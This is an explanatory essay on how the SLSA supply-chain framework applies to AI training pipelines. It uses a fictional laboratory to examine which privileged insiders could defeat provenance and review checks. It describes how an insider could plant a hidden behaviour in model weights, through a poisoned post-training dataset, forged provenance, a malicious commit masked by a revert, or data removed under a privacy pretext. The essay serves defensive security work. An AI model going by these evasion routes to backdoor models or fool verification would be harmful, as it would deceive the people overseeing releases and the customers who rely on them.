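# What the SLSA threat model assumes about privileged insiders, and what carries over to AI training and release

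## What SLSA is and how its terms apply to a training pipeline

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, or SLSA (pronounced "salsa"), is an industry specification for showing that a released program was built from the source code its producer approved, by the process its producer intended, without tampering. The supply chain is every step from source code to the finished file on a user's machine. SLSA sets requirements for the systems that store source code and the systems that build programs from it, and arranges these requirements in levels, with higher levels giving stronger protection. The specification is mainly about software, but its definition of an artifact covers any fixed piece of data, including a file of model weights.

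AI developers have a similar problem. A developer picks one checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training, and puts it through review and evaluation. Customers later use a file derived from that checkpoint, often in another format. In between, an employee with enough access could swap the weights or train them a little further, and the evaluation results would then describe a different model from the one customers use. An employee could also alter the training code or data earlier, so that the checkpoint already has a hidden behaviour when it reaches the evaluators. The results would then be true of the released model, but the evaluators would not have known what to look for.

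SLSA addresses tampering through records that a program can check. The system that builds the software also writes a record, called provenance, of what it built, from which inputs and by which process. The provenance identifies the finished file by a cryptographic digest, a short string computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. Before the software goes into use, a verifier compares the provenance with expectations, such as the approved source repository and build system, and rejects the file if they don't match.

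For ordinary software, SLSA aims to ensure that a review of the source code still holds for the program people run. With models, a reviewer learns fairly little about how the trained model will behave from reading the training code, and learns more from examining the weights after training. A training pipeline therefore needs to guarantee both that the checkpoint came from the reviewed code and data and that the file in production came from the evaluated checkpoint.

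Google's *The New Frontier of Security* (2025) recommends signatures and provenance so that users can confirm that a model came from the developer's approved infrastructure and was trained with the developer's script, but adds that neither rules out malicious intent on the developer's part. SLSA has the same limit. It reduces insider risk "within an organization you trust", but does not protect against an organization that sets out to produce malicious software.

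### From an internal rule at Google to version 1.2

Google modeled SLSA on Binary Authorization for Borg, an internal check on the programs that run on its servers, according to *Introducing SLSA, an End-to-End Framework for Supply Chain Integrity* (2021). By then, Google had used the check for more than eight years and required it for all production workloads. Google announced SLSA in June 2021, after attacks such as the one on SolarWinds, a software vendor whose build system an intruder had altered to add malicious code to every build. SLSA is now a project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body under the Linux Foundation.

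The early draft, version 0.1, had a single scale of four levels. Level 1 required an automated build that generated provenance. Level 2 added version control and a hosted build service that authenticated the provenance, and level 3 required both the source platform and the build platform to meet specific security standards. Level 4 required two people to review every change and the build to be hermetic, meaning roughly that it ran without network access and used only inputs declared in advance. An overview of SLSA from this period listed "insider threats are ruled out" among the things level 4 meant. The current specification claims only "resistance to insider threats" at its highest source level.

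Version 1.0, released on 19 April 2023 (Linux Foundation, *OpenSSF Announces SLSA Version 1.0 Release*, 2023), was much narrower, and the maintainers call it "less ambitious" than the draft in their release notes. Under the single scale, a company that had improved its builds got no credit until its source control reached the same level. Version 1.0 therefore divided the requirements into tracks and included only the Build track. The maintainers postponed the source requirements, hermetic builds and a group of "common" requirements, which had covered access to the platforms and their superusers, because they expected to have to rework them all.

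The source requirements returned in version 1.2, which adds a Source track. SLSA (2025) opened the second release candidate for comment until 24 November 2025, and the final version 1.2 is identical to it. Hermetic builds and the rules on superusers have not returned. The specification mentions hermetic builds as a possible part of a future Build L4, and the superuser rules might one day form a separate track on how companies operate their platforms. According to SLSA's *Current activities*, the community is drafting two more tracks, one on the computing environment in which builds run and one on dependencies.

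The two tracks of version 1.2 have the following levels. Level 0 in either track means no guarantee. A branch is a line of development within a repository, and a protected branch is one where the source control system enforces rules about who may change what.

| Level | Build track | Source track |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Provenance exists, possibly unsigned. Helps against mistakes. | The source is in a version control system. |
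| L2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the provenance. Protects against tampering after the build. | The system preserves the history of changes and issues provenance for each new revision. |
| L3 | A hardened platform keeps builds apart from one another and away from the signing key. Protects against tampering during the build. | The system continuously enforces the organization's own technical controls, for example a rule that tests must pass. |
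| L4 | No such level yet. | Two trusted persons must agree to every change to a protected branch. |

The meaning of "SLSA level 3" in a company's security documents depends on the version and track. Level 3 in version 0.1 included requirements on the source, but Build L3 in version 1.2 has none, so a program can reach it even if a single engineer wrote the code and pushed it without review.

### The vocabulary, with its training counterparts

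SLSA models a build as four steps. A user of the build platform, called the tenant, requests a build and supplies external parameters, which normally include a reference to the source code. The platform's control plane interprets these parameters, fetches the first inputs, prepares an environment and starts the build inside it. The build then runs whatever the tenant has defined, possibly fetching more inputs, and produces one or more output files. Finally, at Build L2 and above, the control plane writes and signs the provenance.

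A training run goes through much the same steps. An engineer submits a job that points to a commit (a fixed revision of the code) and a configuration file. The cluster's scheduler reserves accelerators, loads a container image with the required libraries and starts the job. The training script reads its data and writes checkpoints. A signing service attached to the scheduler can then record what happened. A run spread over thousands of accelerators is still one build, because SLSA treats all the machines that run a distributed build as a single build environment.

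| Term | Meaning in SLSA | Software example | Training counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | What persons directly wrote or reviewed; the start of the chain | A commit in a git repository | Training code and configuration files |
| Build | A process that turns input artifacts into output artifacts | A job on a hosted service such as Travis CI | A training run |
| Dependency | An input to a build that is not source | A package from the Alpine Linux distribution | A dataset, an earlier checkpoint, a container image |
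| Package | The artifact that the producer distributes | A Docker image on a public registry | The released weights |
| External parameters | Inputs that the tenant sets when starting a build | The repository address, the branch, compiler flags | The commit, the configuration file, the starting checkpoint |
| Tenant | A user who defines and starts builds | A developer who uses GitHub Actions | An engineer who launches training runs |
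| Control plane | The part of the platform that starts builds and produces provenance | The service behind GitHub Actions that starts jobs | The cluster's scheduler and its signing service |
| Producer | The organization that owns and releases the software | A software vendor or an open-source project | The AI company |
| Verifier | The party or program that checks provenance | A package registry that checks each upload | A check that runs before serving machines load the weights |

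The build platform includes the control plane and everything else users must trust for the build to run faithfully. The specification lists people and organizations as well as hardware and software. For a training run, the platform therefore includes the accelerators and storage, any cloud company that owns them, and the administrators with privileged access.

SLSA's definitions of publishing and of a registry matter more for models than they might seem to. Publishing a package means attaching a file to a name, and the specification counts release to internal testers as publishing. A model that a company uses only on its own staff's machines is therefore a published package. The registry is whoever has the power to change which file users accept under a given name. In an AI company, the registry may be a single configuration entry that links the production model's name to a particular set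 of weights, together with everyone who can edit that entry.

Maruseac (2024), in slides on Google's approach to AI supply chains, also pairs builds with training and artifacts with models, and sees no need to reinvent security for AI. Google (2023) had already urged model creators to use SLSA with Sigstore, a tool for signing software, and its white paper *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (2024) bases its guidance on Binary Authorization for Borg and SLSA. Practice seems to lag behind this guidance. In the abstract of a talk that OpenSSF (2026) scheduled for 6 October, the speaker describes AI models as still outside SLSA and similar frameworks, and lists unverifiable training environments and unsigned model files among the gaps. The speaker had a working pipeline to present and so had some reason to stress the gap, but the venue was a conference of the foundation that hosts SLSA.

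### Where the fit is loose

SLSA's terms fit training data worst. SLSA defines source as an artifact "directly authored or reviewed by persons, without modification", and does not trace provenance back beyond it. Most training data does not meet this definition. People wrote most of the pages in a web crawl, but the company then filtered, deduplicated and re-encoded them, and no employee read more than a tiny sample. SLSA gives the example of a ZIP archive of source code, which counts as a package because some process built it from something else. A processed web crawl is a package for the same reason, and it is a dependency of any training run that consumes it.

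Some training data does count as source, including demonstrations that contractors write by hand, written rules for the model's conduct, and rubrics for grading its answers, provided that the company stores them as their authors left them. Text that another model generated is source only if a person reviewed it. A developer therefore has to classify each dataset separately. The post-training stages will probably yield more source than pretraining, because their datasets are smaller and more of them are written by hand.

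The label matters because SLSA protects source and dependencies very unequally. Source has its own track, and the highest level requires two-party review. For dependencies, version 1.2 only advises applying SLSA to each one in turn, and even at Build L3 the list of dependencies in the provenance is complete only on a best-effort basis. So a training run could have valid Build L3 provenance that omits a dataset someone had poisoned. A developer can close part of this gap by making the digest of every dataset an external parameter, because Build L3 requires a complete list of external parameters. Google Cloud, reporting on the company's white paper, describes datasets as a new class of dependency and says the tools for storing, changing and retrieving them are less mature than those for code, which suggests the digests may be hard to obtain.

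In Maruseac's account, configuration is intertwined with data, code and models in AI development, and a changed learning rate or data mixture can alter a model without any change to the code. If the configuration is a file in the repository, it is source and the Source track applies. If an engineer types the same values on the command line at launch, the values are external parameters, and a verifier can detect a bad value only by comparing it with the expected one. SLSA advises putting build instructions in a source repository and passing the build a reference to them, which keeps the list of parameters short enough to check. The record that Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose for models shows how many details there are to specify: training scripts and commits, library versions, the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule, batch size and random seeds, the type of accelerator and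 its drivers, a checksum of the training logs, and digests of the output files.

Training also takes far longer than compiling a program, and Google Cloud lists its length and cost among the obstacles to adapting SLSA. Engineers may want to intervene in a run that lasts for weeks. Build L3 allows outside influence on a running build only if the provenance records every such interaction as an external parameter. Each intervention must therefore be recorded there or be a new build that starts from the last checkpoint.

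SLSA rates each artifact separately from its dependencies, because otherwise nobody could reach a level until all their suppliers had. That is a sensible compromise for software. But a model may come from a chain of training runs, each starting from the weights the previous one produced, and the last run can meet Build L3 even if the first has no guarantee at all.

### A fictional laboratory

An invented AI laboratory will serve as the example from here on. Its pipeline has five stages.

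1. Pretraining. Engineers train a model on a large text dataset. The run is a build, the training code is its source, the dataset is a dependency, and the output is the base checkpoint.
2. Post-training. A second build takes the base checkpoint as a dependency, along with demonstrations and preference data, and produces the tuned checkpoint.
3. Evaluation. Testers run the tuned checkpoint through a set of tests. This stage leaves the weights as they are. Its proper output in SLSA's terms is an attestation, an authenticated statement about an artifact, in which the testers tie their results to the digest of the tuned checkpoint.
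4. Format conversion. A program rewrites the tuned checkpoint in the format that the serving machines need, possibly at lower numerical precision. The result is the serving file.
5. Deployment. A verifier checks the serving file's provenance, and the serving machines load it.

Conversion breaks the link between the evaluation and the product because the serving file has a different digest from the checkpoint that the testers examined. Comparing digests therefore can't show that the two are the same model. The laboratory must treat the conversion as a build, with the tuned checkpoint as its declared input and provenance of its own. Otherwise, the evaluation results can't be linked to anything after stage 3.

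Forty-nine people work there. Forty are engineers, who write and review the training code, prepare data and launch runs. They are tenants on the build platform. Six are platform administrators, who operate the cluster, the scheduler and the service that signs provenance. Two maintain the verifier's expectations, meaning the approved repositories, builders and parameters that a serving file's provenance must match. The last is the chief executive, who can instruct or dismiss any of the other 48. SLSA has no separate role for someone in that position.

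The verifier follows an arrangement that SLSA sketches for a small software team, in which security staff define the expectations and keep them in a database, and each machine queries the database automatically before it runs anything. SLSA describes use within a single organization as its easiest application, because trust does not have to cross a company boundary. But such use also lacks a separation that open-source users often have, since a public package registry usually does not work for the developers whose packages it checks. In the laboratory, the producer, the platform operators and the people who maintain the verifier all have the same employer.

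### Nine points of attack

SLSA sorts threats by the place in the supply chain where they arise and gives each place a letter. Applied to the laboratory, they are these:

- (A) Producer: the laboratory itself decides to release a harmful model.
- (B) Modifying the source: an engineer gets a bad change to the training code past the review process, or around it.
- (C) Source code management: someone who administers the repository, or has broken into it, changes the code from behind the review system.
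- (D) External build parameters: an engineer runs the official training job on an unofficial branch or with an altered configuration.
- (E) Build process: someone tampers with a run in progress, or gets the platform to sign false provenance.
- (F) Artifact publication: someone uploads weights that the official pipeline did not produce.
- (G) Distribution channel: someone replaces the weights in storage, or on their way to the serving machines.
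- (H) Package selection: the serving system requests the wrong model, perhaps one with a confusingly similar name.
- (I) Usage: a customer uses a sound model in an unsafe way.

SLSA's requirements apply mainly to B through G. It has no direct remedy for A, does not address I, and at H helps with some kinds of name confusion but not others. The specification illustrates most of the points with real incidents. The clearest insider case is at B, where a contractor for the cryptocurrency exchange SushiSwap used their access to the repository to redirect funds to themselves. A second person reviewing the change could have stopped it. The example for E is SolarWinds. The example for F is Codecov, where an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file directly to the storage from which users downloaded.

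The threat letters have changed between versions of SLSA. Google's 2021 announcement labeled the submission of bad code A and listed SolarWinds under D, so a company's threat analysis based on an early draft will not match the list above.

Dependency threats and verification threats have no letter of their own. Dependency threats are the lettered threats applied one step further up the supply chain. For example, tampering with the program that filters the pretraining data is an attack on the build of the dataset, and it affects the model trained on it. Verification threats are threats to the checking itself. In the specification's example, an adversary edits the recorded expectations so that the verifier also accepts a malicious repository, then builds from that repository in the normal way. The check passes because the provenance is genuine, the signature is valid, and the repository matches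 the edited expectations. In the laboratory, two people maintain the records that such an adversary would need to change.

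## Listing which insiders SLSA trusts

The SLSA specification does not list the people it trusts. Its assumptions about them are spread across the definitions, the requirements and the threat analysis, so a reader who wants to know which employees could defeat the checks has to read all three.

SLSA defines a tenant as an "untrusted user" and an administrator as a privileged user who may be able to tamper with builds or the control plane. Administrators manage the control plane, which is "trusted to be outside the tenant's control". In an AI company, these definitions make the engineers who launch training runs untrusted and the people who operate the cluster trusted.

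SLSA also relies on its assumptions about what an adversary can't do. In the chapter on verifying builds, the adversary can start a build and publish to the registry, but can't write to the source repository and has no "insider access to any trusted systems". In the matching chapter on source code, the adversary can create revisions but can't subvert the controls that the source control system enforces. Both chapters therefore assume that nobody with privileged access to these systems is hostile.

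In SLSA's provenance format, a build can have internal parameters, which the platform sets, alongside the tenant's external parameters. Verifiers need not check the internal parameters, "because the build platform is already trusted". If administrators apply a default setting to every training job, that setting could count as an internal parameter, and a verifier that followed the specification might never check it.

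"Trusted" means different things in different tracks. In the Source track, a trusted person is someone the organization has authorized to propose and approve changes. This trust is a permission, and Source L4 exists because one such person's approval isn't enough. The same engineer can be a trusted person when approving a code change and an untrusted tenant when launching the run that uses it.

### The adversary profiles

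SLSA advises anyone assessing a build platform or source control system to consider how well it would resist three types of adversary. Each type also has the powers of those above it in the table. The "target" is the build the adversary wants to corrupt.

| Adversary | Powers on a build platform | Powers in source control |
|---|---|---|
| Project contributor | Starts builds, sets their parameters and runs any code inside them; reads the target's source, copies it and builds from an altered copy | Proposes changes to protected branches; uploads new content |
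| Project maintainer | Starts builds under the target project's identity; changes the target's source and builds from it; changes the target's configuration | Defines the repository's purpose; adds and removes contributors and their permissions; changes the security controls and the rules for accepting changes |
| Platform administrator | Runs any code on the platform; reads and alters network traffic; obtains the control plane's cryptographic secrets; logs in to running builds | Changes the source while bypassing the maintainers' controls; changes how the system itself behaves; obtains its cryptographic secrets |

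Because the table lists administrators, an assessor should ask what would stop them. Their inclusion does not mean that any SLSA level does.

In SLSA's threat model, an adversary attacking a build platform wants to slip unofficial behaviour into a package without detection. In formal terms, suppose a build with external parameters P produces a file with digest X, and a build with external parameters P′ produces a file with digest Y. The adversary wants provenance indicating that P produced Y.

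In the fictional laboratory, P could be the reviewed post-training configuration, and P′ the same configuration with an added dataset that teaches the model a hidden behaviour. If an engineer runs P′ openly, the platform records that P′ produced Y, and the verifier rejects the file because P′ doesn't match its expectations. To get the file accepted, the engineer needs a false record, which an administrator who can use the signing key can write.

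The two columns list the same job titles, but the trust boundary is different in each. Maintainers are tenants on a build platform, and Build L3 has to withstand attacks by them. In source control, however, maintainers can change the controls that restrict them. In one of SLSA's examples, a repository administrator on GitHub removes the review requirement for a branch, pushes a change and then restores the requirement to hide what happened.

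The Source track's continuity rule partly addresses this. If a control lapses, the organization can claim it again only from a later revision onward. The gap would then show in the source control system's attestations, provided the system detects the lapse and records it accurately. SLSA therefore advises consumers to trust a source control system only if they are confident in its safeguards against repository administrators.

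Therefore, if three of the laboratory's forty engineers can change the training repository's settings, the laboratory trusts those three more than the other 37. It also trusts whoever administers the source control system. If the laboratory hosts its own repository, the administrators are probably the six people who run the cluster. Otherwise, they work for the hosting company.

### What "insider" means at Build L3

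The SLSA specification makes two statements about Build L3 that seem to contradict each other. It lists as a benefit that the level prevents tampering during the build by "insider threats, compromised credentials, or other tenants". But its chapter on verification warns that the level gives no protection when someone, such as "a malicious insider", subverts the platform.

The two passages concern different insiders. L3 requires provenance to resist forgery "by tenants" and builds to be isolated from one another and from the platform's secrets. These requirements protect against an insider at the producer, who uses the platform as a tenant. The warning concerns an insider who administers the platform. The same passage calls L3 provenance accurate and trustworthy on the assumption that the verifier trusts the platform.

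Two entries in the threat list show how SLSA treats a build platform's tenants and administrators differently. In the first, a project owner, who is a tenant of the platform, uses a debugging feature to log in remotely and alter a build in progress. SLSA's solution is to require Build L3 provenance to list every external parameter, including the remote session, so the verifier finds an unexpected parameter and rejects the file. In the second, the platform lets its on-call engineers log in to build machines, and an adversary uses that access to alter a build in progress. This entry cites no such requirement and only advises consumers to refuse the platform's provenance unless they trust its controls on administrators.

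In open-source projects, these insiders usually have different employers, since the maintainer belongs to the project and the administrator works for the company that runs the build service. An AI company with its own cluster employs both, and its staff may call both insiders. If the company says Build L3 protects its models against dishonest insiders, readers may not know whether this includes the people who run the cluster, because the level itself covers only the tenants.

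Even against tenants, SLSA limits L3 to making sure that "a well-intentioned build runs securely", and does not require the platform to stop a producer from running a risky one. A maintainer who launches a harmful build will therefore get valid L3 provenance for it. L3 makes that provenance hard to falsify, but acting on what it shows is left to the Source track and to checks against the verifier's expectations.

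SLSA's trust in platforms is a deliberate compromise. One of its guiding principles is to trust a few platforms and verify the many artifacts they produce, because checking a platform is slow manual work while checking an artifact is easy to automate. Another is to trust code instead of individuals. For open source, SLSA describes the benefit as trusting a small number of build platforms instead of many thousands of developers with upload permissions. In the laboratory, the same arrangement reduces the number of people who could forge a training record from 46 to six, but it also makes each of the six more valuable to bribe or threaten.

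### Why administrator abuse has no level

Most entries in SLSA's threat list have a label that indicates the remedy. "Build L3" or "Source L4" means that a requirement of that level addresses the threat, and "expectations" means that the verifier catches it by comparing provenance with approved values. The entries for abuse by repository, source platform and build platform administrators have the label "verification". This label is different from the category of verification threats described earlier.

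The solutions in these entries explain the label. Under SLSA, the platform must have controls that prevent and detect abuse by administrators, and consumers should reject the platform's claims unless they trust those controls to be sufficient. The consumer therefore has to judge the platform before relying on anything it signs, because later checks may come too late. In one example, an employee of a code-hosting company installs a malicious version of its server, which sends altered source code to one build client and the normal code to everyone else, so reviewers who look at the repository see nothing wrong.

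The verifier's root of trust records the consumer's judgement as a maximum level for each recognized builder. The verifier may set this level below the one the platform claims. In SLSA's sample configuration, one builder claims Build L3, but its maximum is set at L2. A laboratory could likewise set a lower maximum for a cluster whose administrators work without supervision. The verifier would still treat a file from that cluster the same way whether an honest administrator had overseen it or a dishonest one had forged its record.

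To help with the decision, SLSA provides questions for the platform's operator. They include how employees could use privileged access to influence a build, what would detect or prevent this, and roughly how many employees have such access. The specification does not define which answers are acceptable. The operator can assess itself, in which case it should publish its evidence online, or it can hire an outside auditor and keep the evidence private. In SLSA's example of a small software team, the people who implement the platform certify it themselves. If the laboratory did the same, its six administrators would be vouching for the controls on their own access.

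One binding rule is that a build platform must follow "industry security best practices", including proper access controls and management of cryptographic secrets, to conform to the specification at all. But SLSA leaves the exact definition of a secure platform out of scope, so one assessor could fail a platform that gives every administrator unsupervised use of the signing key, while another could pass it.

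SLSA could have set a level for controls on administrators. An assessor already has to examine the isolation between builds by hand before trusting a platform at Build L3, and could examine these controls the same way. Instead, SLSA leaves each consumer to decide how much control is enough, and two companies with the same Build L3 claim can differ greatly in what a single administrator can do. SLSA treats verifiers similarly. A verifier can issue a signed summary of its checks for others to rely on, but the summary doesn't protect them against a malicious insider at the verifier.

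### Deterrence at Build L2

Build L2 explicitly relies on people's fear of consequences. The platform needs "some security control" to keep tenants from tampering with the provenance, but SLSA sets no minimum strength for it. The control is meant to deter adversaries who would face legal or financial risk for evading it, and the specification gives the example of employees who might get fired.

The threat list includes an attack that Build L2 does not prevent. A platform generates its provenance in the control plane, as L2 requires, but a build can break out of its container and reach the signing key. An engineer could use this weakness to sign a false training record, but doing so would mean attacking the company's own platform, which would be hard to explain as a mistake. At Build L1, the provenance may be unsigned and incomplete, and a wrong entry could easily be an honest mistake.

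This can be enough for many companies. Most engineers value their jobs, and plain misconduct is harder to rationalize than a shortcut. But dismissal deters people only if they expect the company to find out and act, and if they still want the job. An engineer who is about to leave has less to lose, and so does one who is paid several times their salary by a foreign government. An outsider with a stolen account can't be fired, and dismissal is a weak threat against an executive who decides who gets fired.

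At Build L3, SLSA no longer relies on deterring tenants, because forging the provenance should require an exploit "beyond the capabilities of most adversaries". But an administrator who can already use the signing key needs no exploit, so moving the platform from L2 to L3 may change very little for that person. The company then has only deterrence and whatever controls it has added on its own.

### The malicious producer

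Threat A, the first on SLSA's list, is a producer that "intentionally produces code that harms the consumer" or otherwise doesn't deserve the consumer's trust. SLSA states that its controls cannot directly mitigate this threat, so consumers need another reason to trust the organization. The specification suggests that the code may be open source, with enough active users that someone is likely to notice a bad change, or that the organization may have strong legal or reputational reasons to behave well. SLSA calls the decision "a judgement call with no straightforward answer".

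The specification's real-world example of a malicious producer is SpySheriff, a supposed anti-spyware program that was itself malicious. SLSA could at least make malicious behaviour in open-source software easier to find by forcing it into the public source code, but it offers no solution to a malicious producer of closed-source software.

An AI company that keeps its code and weights private gives outsiders nothing to inspect. Publishing the weights would help less than publishing source code does, because nobody can work out how a model behaves by reading its weights, as a programmer can with a program. Customers therefore have to rely on deterrence again, in this case through legal and reputational incentives on the company itself.

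Whether an act falls under threat A depends on whose intent it serves. SLSA defines a source threat as introducing a change that does not reflect the producer's intent. Under the Source track, the organization that owns the repository decides what the software is for and how changes get in. The same line of training code is therefore a source threat if one engineer added it secretly, but falls under threat A if the laboratory wanted it there.

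SLSA's *Threats and mitigations*, the threat list for version 0.1, acknowledged that intent is hard to observe and approximated an organization's intent as approval from two authorized representatives. This approximation cannot distinguish two colluding employees from the company. The list also gave the example of a popular extension whose author sells the rights to a new owner, who then makes it mine bitcoin at the users' expense. SLSA does not protect against this because the new owner follows every required process.

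The laboratory's chief executive is hard to place in this scheme. Suppose the executive orders staff to build a hidden behaviour into the model without telling the board. Customers would regard the laboratory as a malicious producer, while the board would regard the executive as an insider who has subverted the company's intent. SLSA's claim to reduce insider risk covers only organizations that the consumer trusts, and SLSA has no rule for deciding whose intent counts as the organization's.

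A company can narrow the problem by defining the producer more narrowly, since SLSA allows a producer to be a team within a company or even an individual. The laboratory could treat its post-training team as the producer and its deployment group as the consumer. The deployment group would then have to ask why it should trust the post-training team. This could expose a rogue team, but it does little against someone who manages both groups.

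### What version 0.1 asked of administrators

The early draft had rules for administrators. SLSA's *Requirements* included a short group of requirements for every trusted system in the supply chain. "Access" required all physical and remote access to be "rare, logged, and gated behind multi-party approval". Under "Superusers", only "a small number of platform admins may override the guarantees listed here", and a second platform administrator had to approve each override. A third item called for a baseline security standard that the maintainers had yet to choose.

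These rules were less settled than they sound. The draft threat list assigned abuse by a source platform administrator to SLSA 4, the highest level, but gave the mitigation as "TBD". The entry for build platform administrators was an unfinished note. For project owners, the draft called for the same controls to apply to everyone, with or without administrator rights, but acknowledged that most existing platforms, if not all, did not address the threat properly. On GitHub, an owner could switch off the setting that applied the rules to administrators, push a change and switch the setting back on. The draft gave no solution. The maintainers may have set the rule aside partly because few platforms could meet it.

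Version 1.0 turned the rules into questions. When SLSA (2023) presented the release candidate, it described a list of prompts for evaluating build systems that included some content from the draft's common requirements. In the version 1.0 release notes, SLSA describes the prompts as covering similar ground to the old rules "in a different form". The limit to a small number of administrators became a question about how many employees have privileged access, and approval by a second person became an example of a control that the operator might mention in its answer.

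SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* for version 1.0 replaces the unfinished note on build platform administrators with a full entry, which includes the on-call example and the "verification" label. This version describes the danger more clearly, though it also stopped requiring a specific remedy.

Version 1.2 keeps a small part of the two-person rule. It allows an organization to remove content from a repository's history to meet legal or privacy obligations, but recommends that the system require an administrator and at least one other trusted person to act together to do so. The draft required two-party approval for such deletions.

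The old rules would move to a proposed Platform Operations track. Mark Lodato opened an item for the track in SLSA's *Issues*, the project's public task list, on 11 October 2023 and marked it as a major effort with several parts. Version 1.1 of SLSA's *Future directions* proposed the track only for build platforms, and version 1.2 extended the proposal to source platforms. The track might include approval, logging and auditing of all access to infrastructure, cryptographic secrets and privileged debugging tools. The outline does not repeat the rule that a second administrator must approve every override.

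The track had made little visible progress by early October 2026. In its working draft of the next version, SLSA still describes what such a track "could" provide and says the old common requirements "may or may not" form its basis. The same draft already describes levels for the Build Environment and Dependency tracks. For now, a company cannot claim any SLSA level for how it controls platform administrators.

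### From contributor to executive

The table below applies these rules to the laboratory, assuming it meets Build L3 and Source L4 and checks provenance before deployment. An ordinary engineer acting alone then can't change the official training code or forge a training record. But nine of the 49 people hold roles that no level restricts: the six platform administrators, the two who maintain the verifier's expectations, and the chief executive. Any engineers who can change the repository's settings are nearly as unrestricted.

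| Insider | Powers | SLSA requirement that applies | What is left to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor: an engineer without special rights | Launches runs with any code and parameters; proposes changes | Source L4 review; Build L3 isolation and provenance; the verifier's expectations | The second reviewer's care; the absence of exploitable flaws in the platform |
| Maintainer: an engineer who controls the training repository's settings | Changes the official configuration; can weaken or switch off review | The same, plus the rule that attestations must show lapses in a control | The source control system's ability to stop or expose the maintainer |
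| Source control administrator | Changes code behind the review system; alters the system or signs false attestations | No level; the "verification" label | The administrator, and the controls of whoever hosts the repository |
| Build platform administrator | Enters a live training run; alters the control plane; signs false provenance | No level; unspecified "best practices" and the "verification" label | The administrator, and the laboratory's own controls |
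| Maintainer of the verifier's expectations | Approves a different repository, builder or set of parameters | No level; SLSA advises some form of authorization for changes, such as two-party review | Both people who hold the job, unless each needs the other's approval |
| Chief executive | Instructs or dismisses any of the others; decides what the laboratory intends to release | None; threat A | The executive, and the legal and reputational pressure on the laboratory |

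## Requiring two-person review of code, data and configuration

Engineers at the laboratory need permission to change the training code, so access controls can't stop a dishonest engineer from misusing that permission. At Source L4, *Source*, the SLSA version 1.2 chapter on source control requirements, requires at least two trusted persons to agree to every change before it enters a protected branch. Trusted persons must be human.

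A change meets the rule if one trusted person uploads it and another reviews it, or if someone else uploads it and two trusted persons review it. A contractor without trusted status could therefore propose a change to the training code, but two trusted engineers would have to approve it. The rule does not specify who picks the reviewer or require the reviewer to know the code. If all forty engineers are trusted persons, the author of a change to the reward code could ask a colleague who only works on data storage to review it. SLSA lists expert review as an optional extra, which requires named experts for each part of the repository to approve changes to that part.

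Approval must cover the final version of the change. Otherwise, an engineer could get a harmless version approved and add a bad line before merging it. Approval also applies to only one context, such as a particular branch of a repository, although SLSA still allows well-understood automatic merges. The system must also show reviewers clearly what accepting the change would do. For plain text, it must show the differences between the old and new versions. For other files, SLSA only recommends that it show something a person can understand, such as a rendered image.

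The rule about contexts is awkward for research. Engineers experiment on unprotected branches, where L4 does not apply, and sometimes an experiment yields a checkpoint good enough to release. Reviewing the code afterwards doesn't change the record of the run, which still points to a commit that nobody had reviewed when the run started. The laboratory has to either repeat the run from reviewed code, which could take weeks, or make an exception for a model its customers will use.

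SLSA describes how reviewers can also miss a malicious commit if a later commit in the same proposal undoes it. They see only the net difference, which contains nothing harmful, but an ordinary merge adds the malicious commit to the main branch's history. This is a serious problem for a training pipeline because a job can point to any commit. An engineer could launch the official run from the malicious commit, and a verifier that only checks whether the commit is reachable from the main branch would accept the result. The laboratory can prevent this by squashing each approved proposal into a single new commit, which keeps the malicious one out of the branch.

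### History, continuity and deletion

Source L2 keeps people from erasing the record of what they changed. The source control system must record every change to a branch, including who made it and when, and each new revision must build on the current one. In git, this means blocking the "force push", a command that can overwrite earlier history. Tags, the names that mark releases, must keep pointing to the same revision. The system must also write source provenance for each new revision when the change happens, so that nobody can fabricate the history later.

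At Source L3, the system enforces the organization's own controls, and its attestations show which controls applied to each revision. The organization must document what each control means. Two-party review at L4 relies on these L3 requirements, including the continuity rule, under which a lapsed control counts again only from a later revision.

A company's SLSA claims begin at the revision where it adopts a level and don't cover earlier ones. A laboratory that adopts L4 today may therefore still be training with code that one engineer wrote two years ago and nobody else read. It would have to review the old code separately.

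The source control system reports a revision's level in a signed summary, but the specification's list of permitted values stops at Source L3. This looks like an oversight, since the same chapter defines L4. A company can work around it by declaring two-party review as its own property and setting its verifier to require that property. SLSA reserves names starting with ORG_SOURCE_ for such properties.

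Permanent history can conflict with the law, for example when a court orders a company to delete something. SLSA therefore allows organizations to remove files, history and metadata for legal or privacy reasons. The organization must document its removal process. SLSA recommends, but does not require, logging each removal and involving a second person, and the logs may stay private. Removals under this process are also exempt from the continuity rule.

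Such removals are probably rare for source code, but they could become routine for training data as people ask the laboratory to delete their personal information or licences expire. An insider could add poisoned documents to a dataset, wait until the model had learned from them, and then remove them under cover of a privacy request. If the training run's provenance included the dataset's digest, an investigator could tell that the stored copy had changed, but not what it used to contain. The laboratory should therefore require two people for every removal. Someone outside the data team should keep the log, with the digest of each deleted file and the request that justified deleting it.

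### What a reviewer can see

L4 works best when reading a change is enough to understand it. For a training pipeline, this depends on what the change affects.

| Item | What the reviewer sees | Can the reviewer tell what the change does? |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Program text, line by line | Mostly, as far as the program is concerned. The effect on the model's behaviour is harder to predict. |
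| Hyperparameters, such as the learning rate | One number in place of another | Rarely, without a test run |
| Data mixture | Names of datasets and their proportions | Only that the proportions or names changed. The contents are elsewhere. |
| Reward definition, which scores the model's answers during training | Program text, a written rubric or the name of a trained reward model | The criteria are readable if they are text. How the model will learn to satisfy them is not. |
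| System prompt, the standing instructions for the deployed model | Plain text | Mostly, and the reviewer can try the new prompt before approving it |
| Weights | A new digest for a file of billions of numbers | No |

Exempting configuration files from review would be riskier than exempting documentation, because a training configuration can name a dataset or a starting checkpoint as well as a learning rate. A company will still be tempted to do it, since engineers may adjust hyperparameters many times a day. SLSA's threat list shows how even a documentation exemption can be abused. In its example, a producer requires two reviewers for everything except documentation, which it identifies by the .md file extension, and an adversary submits a malicious program called help.md. If the company wants a lighter process for learning rates, it should at least keep dataset and checkpoint references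 in a separate file that two people must review.

If the data mixture identifies a dataset only by its storage location, anyone who can write to that location can replace the data without creating a change to review. If the mixture uses the dataset's digest instead, changing the data requires a visible edit, but reviewers see only one digest replaced by another, which doesn't tell them what changed in the data.

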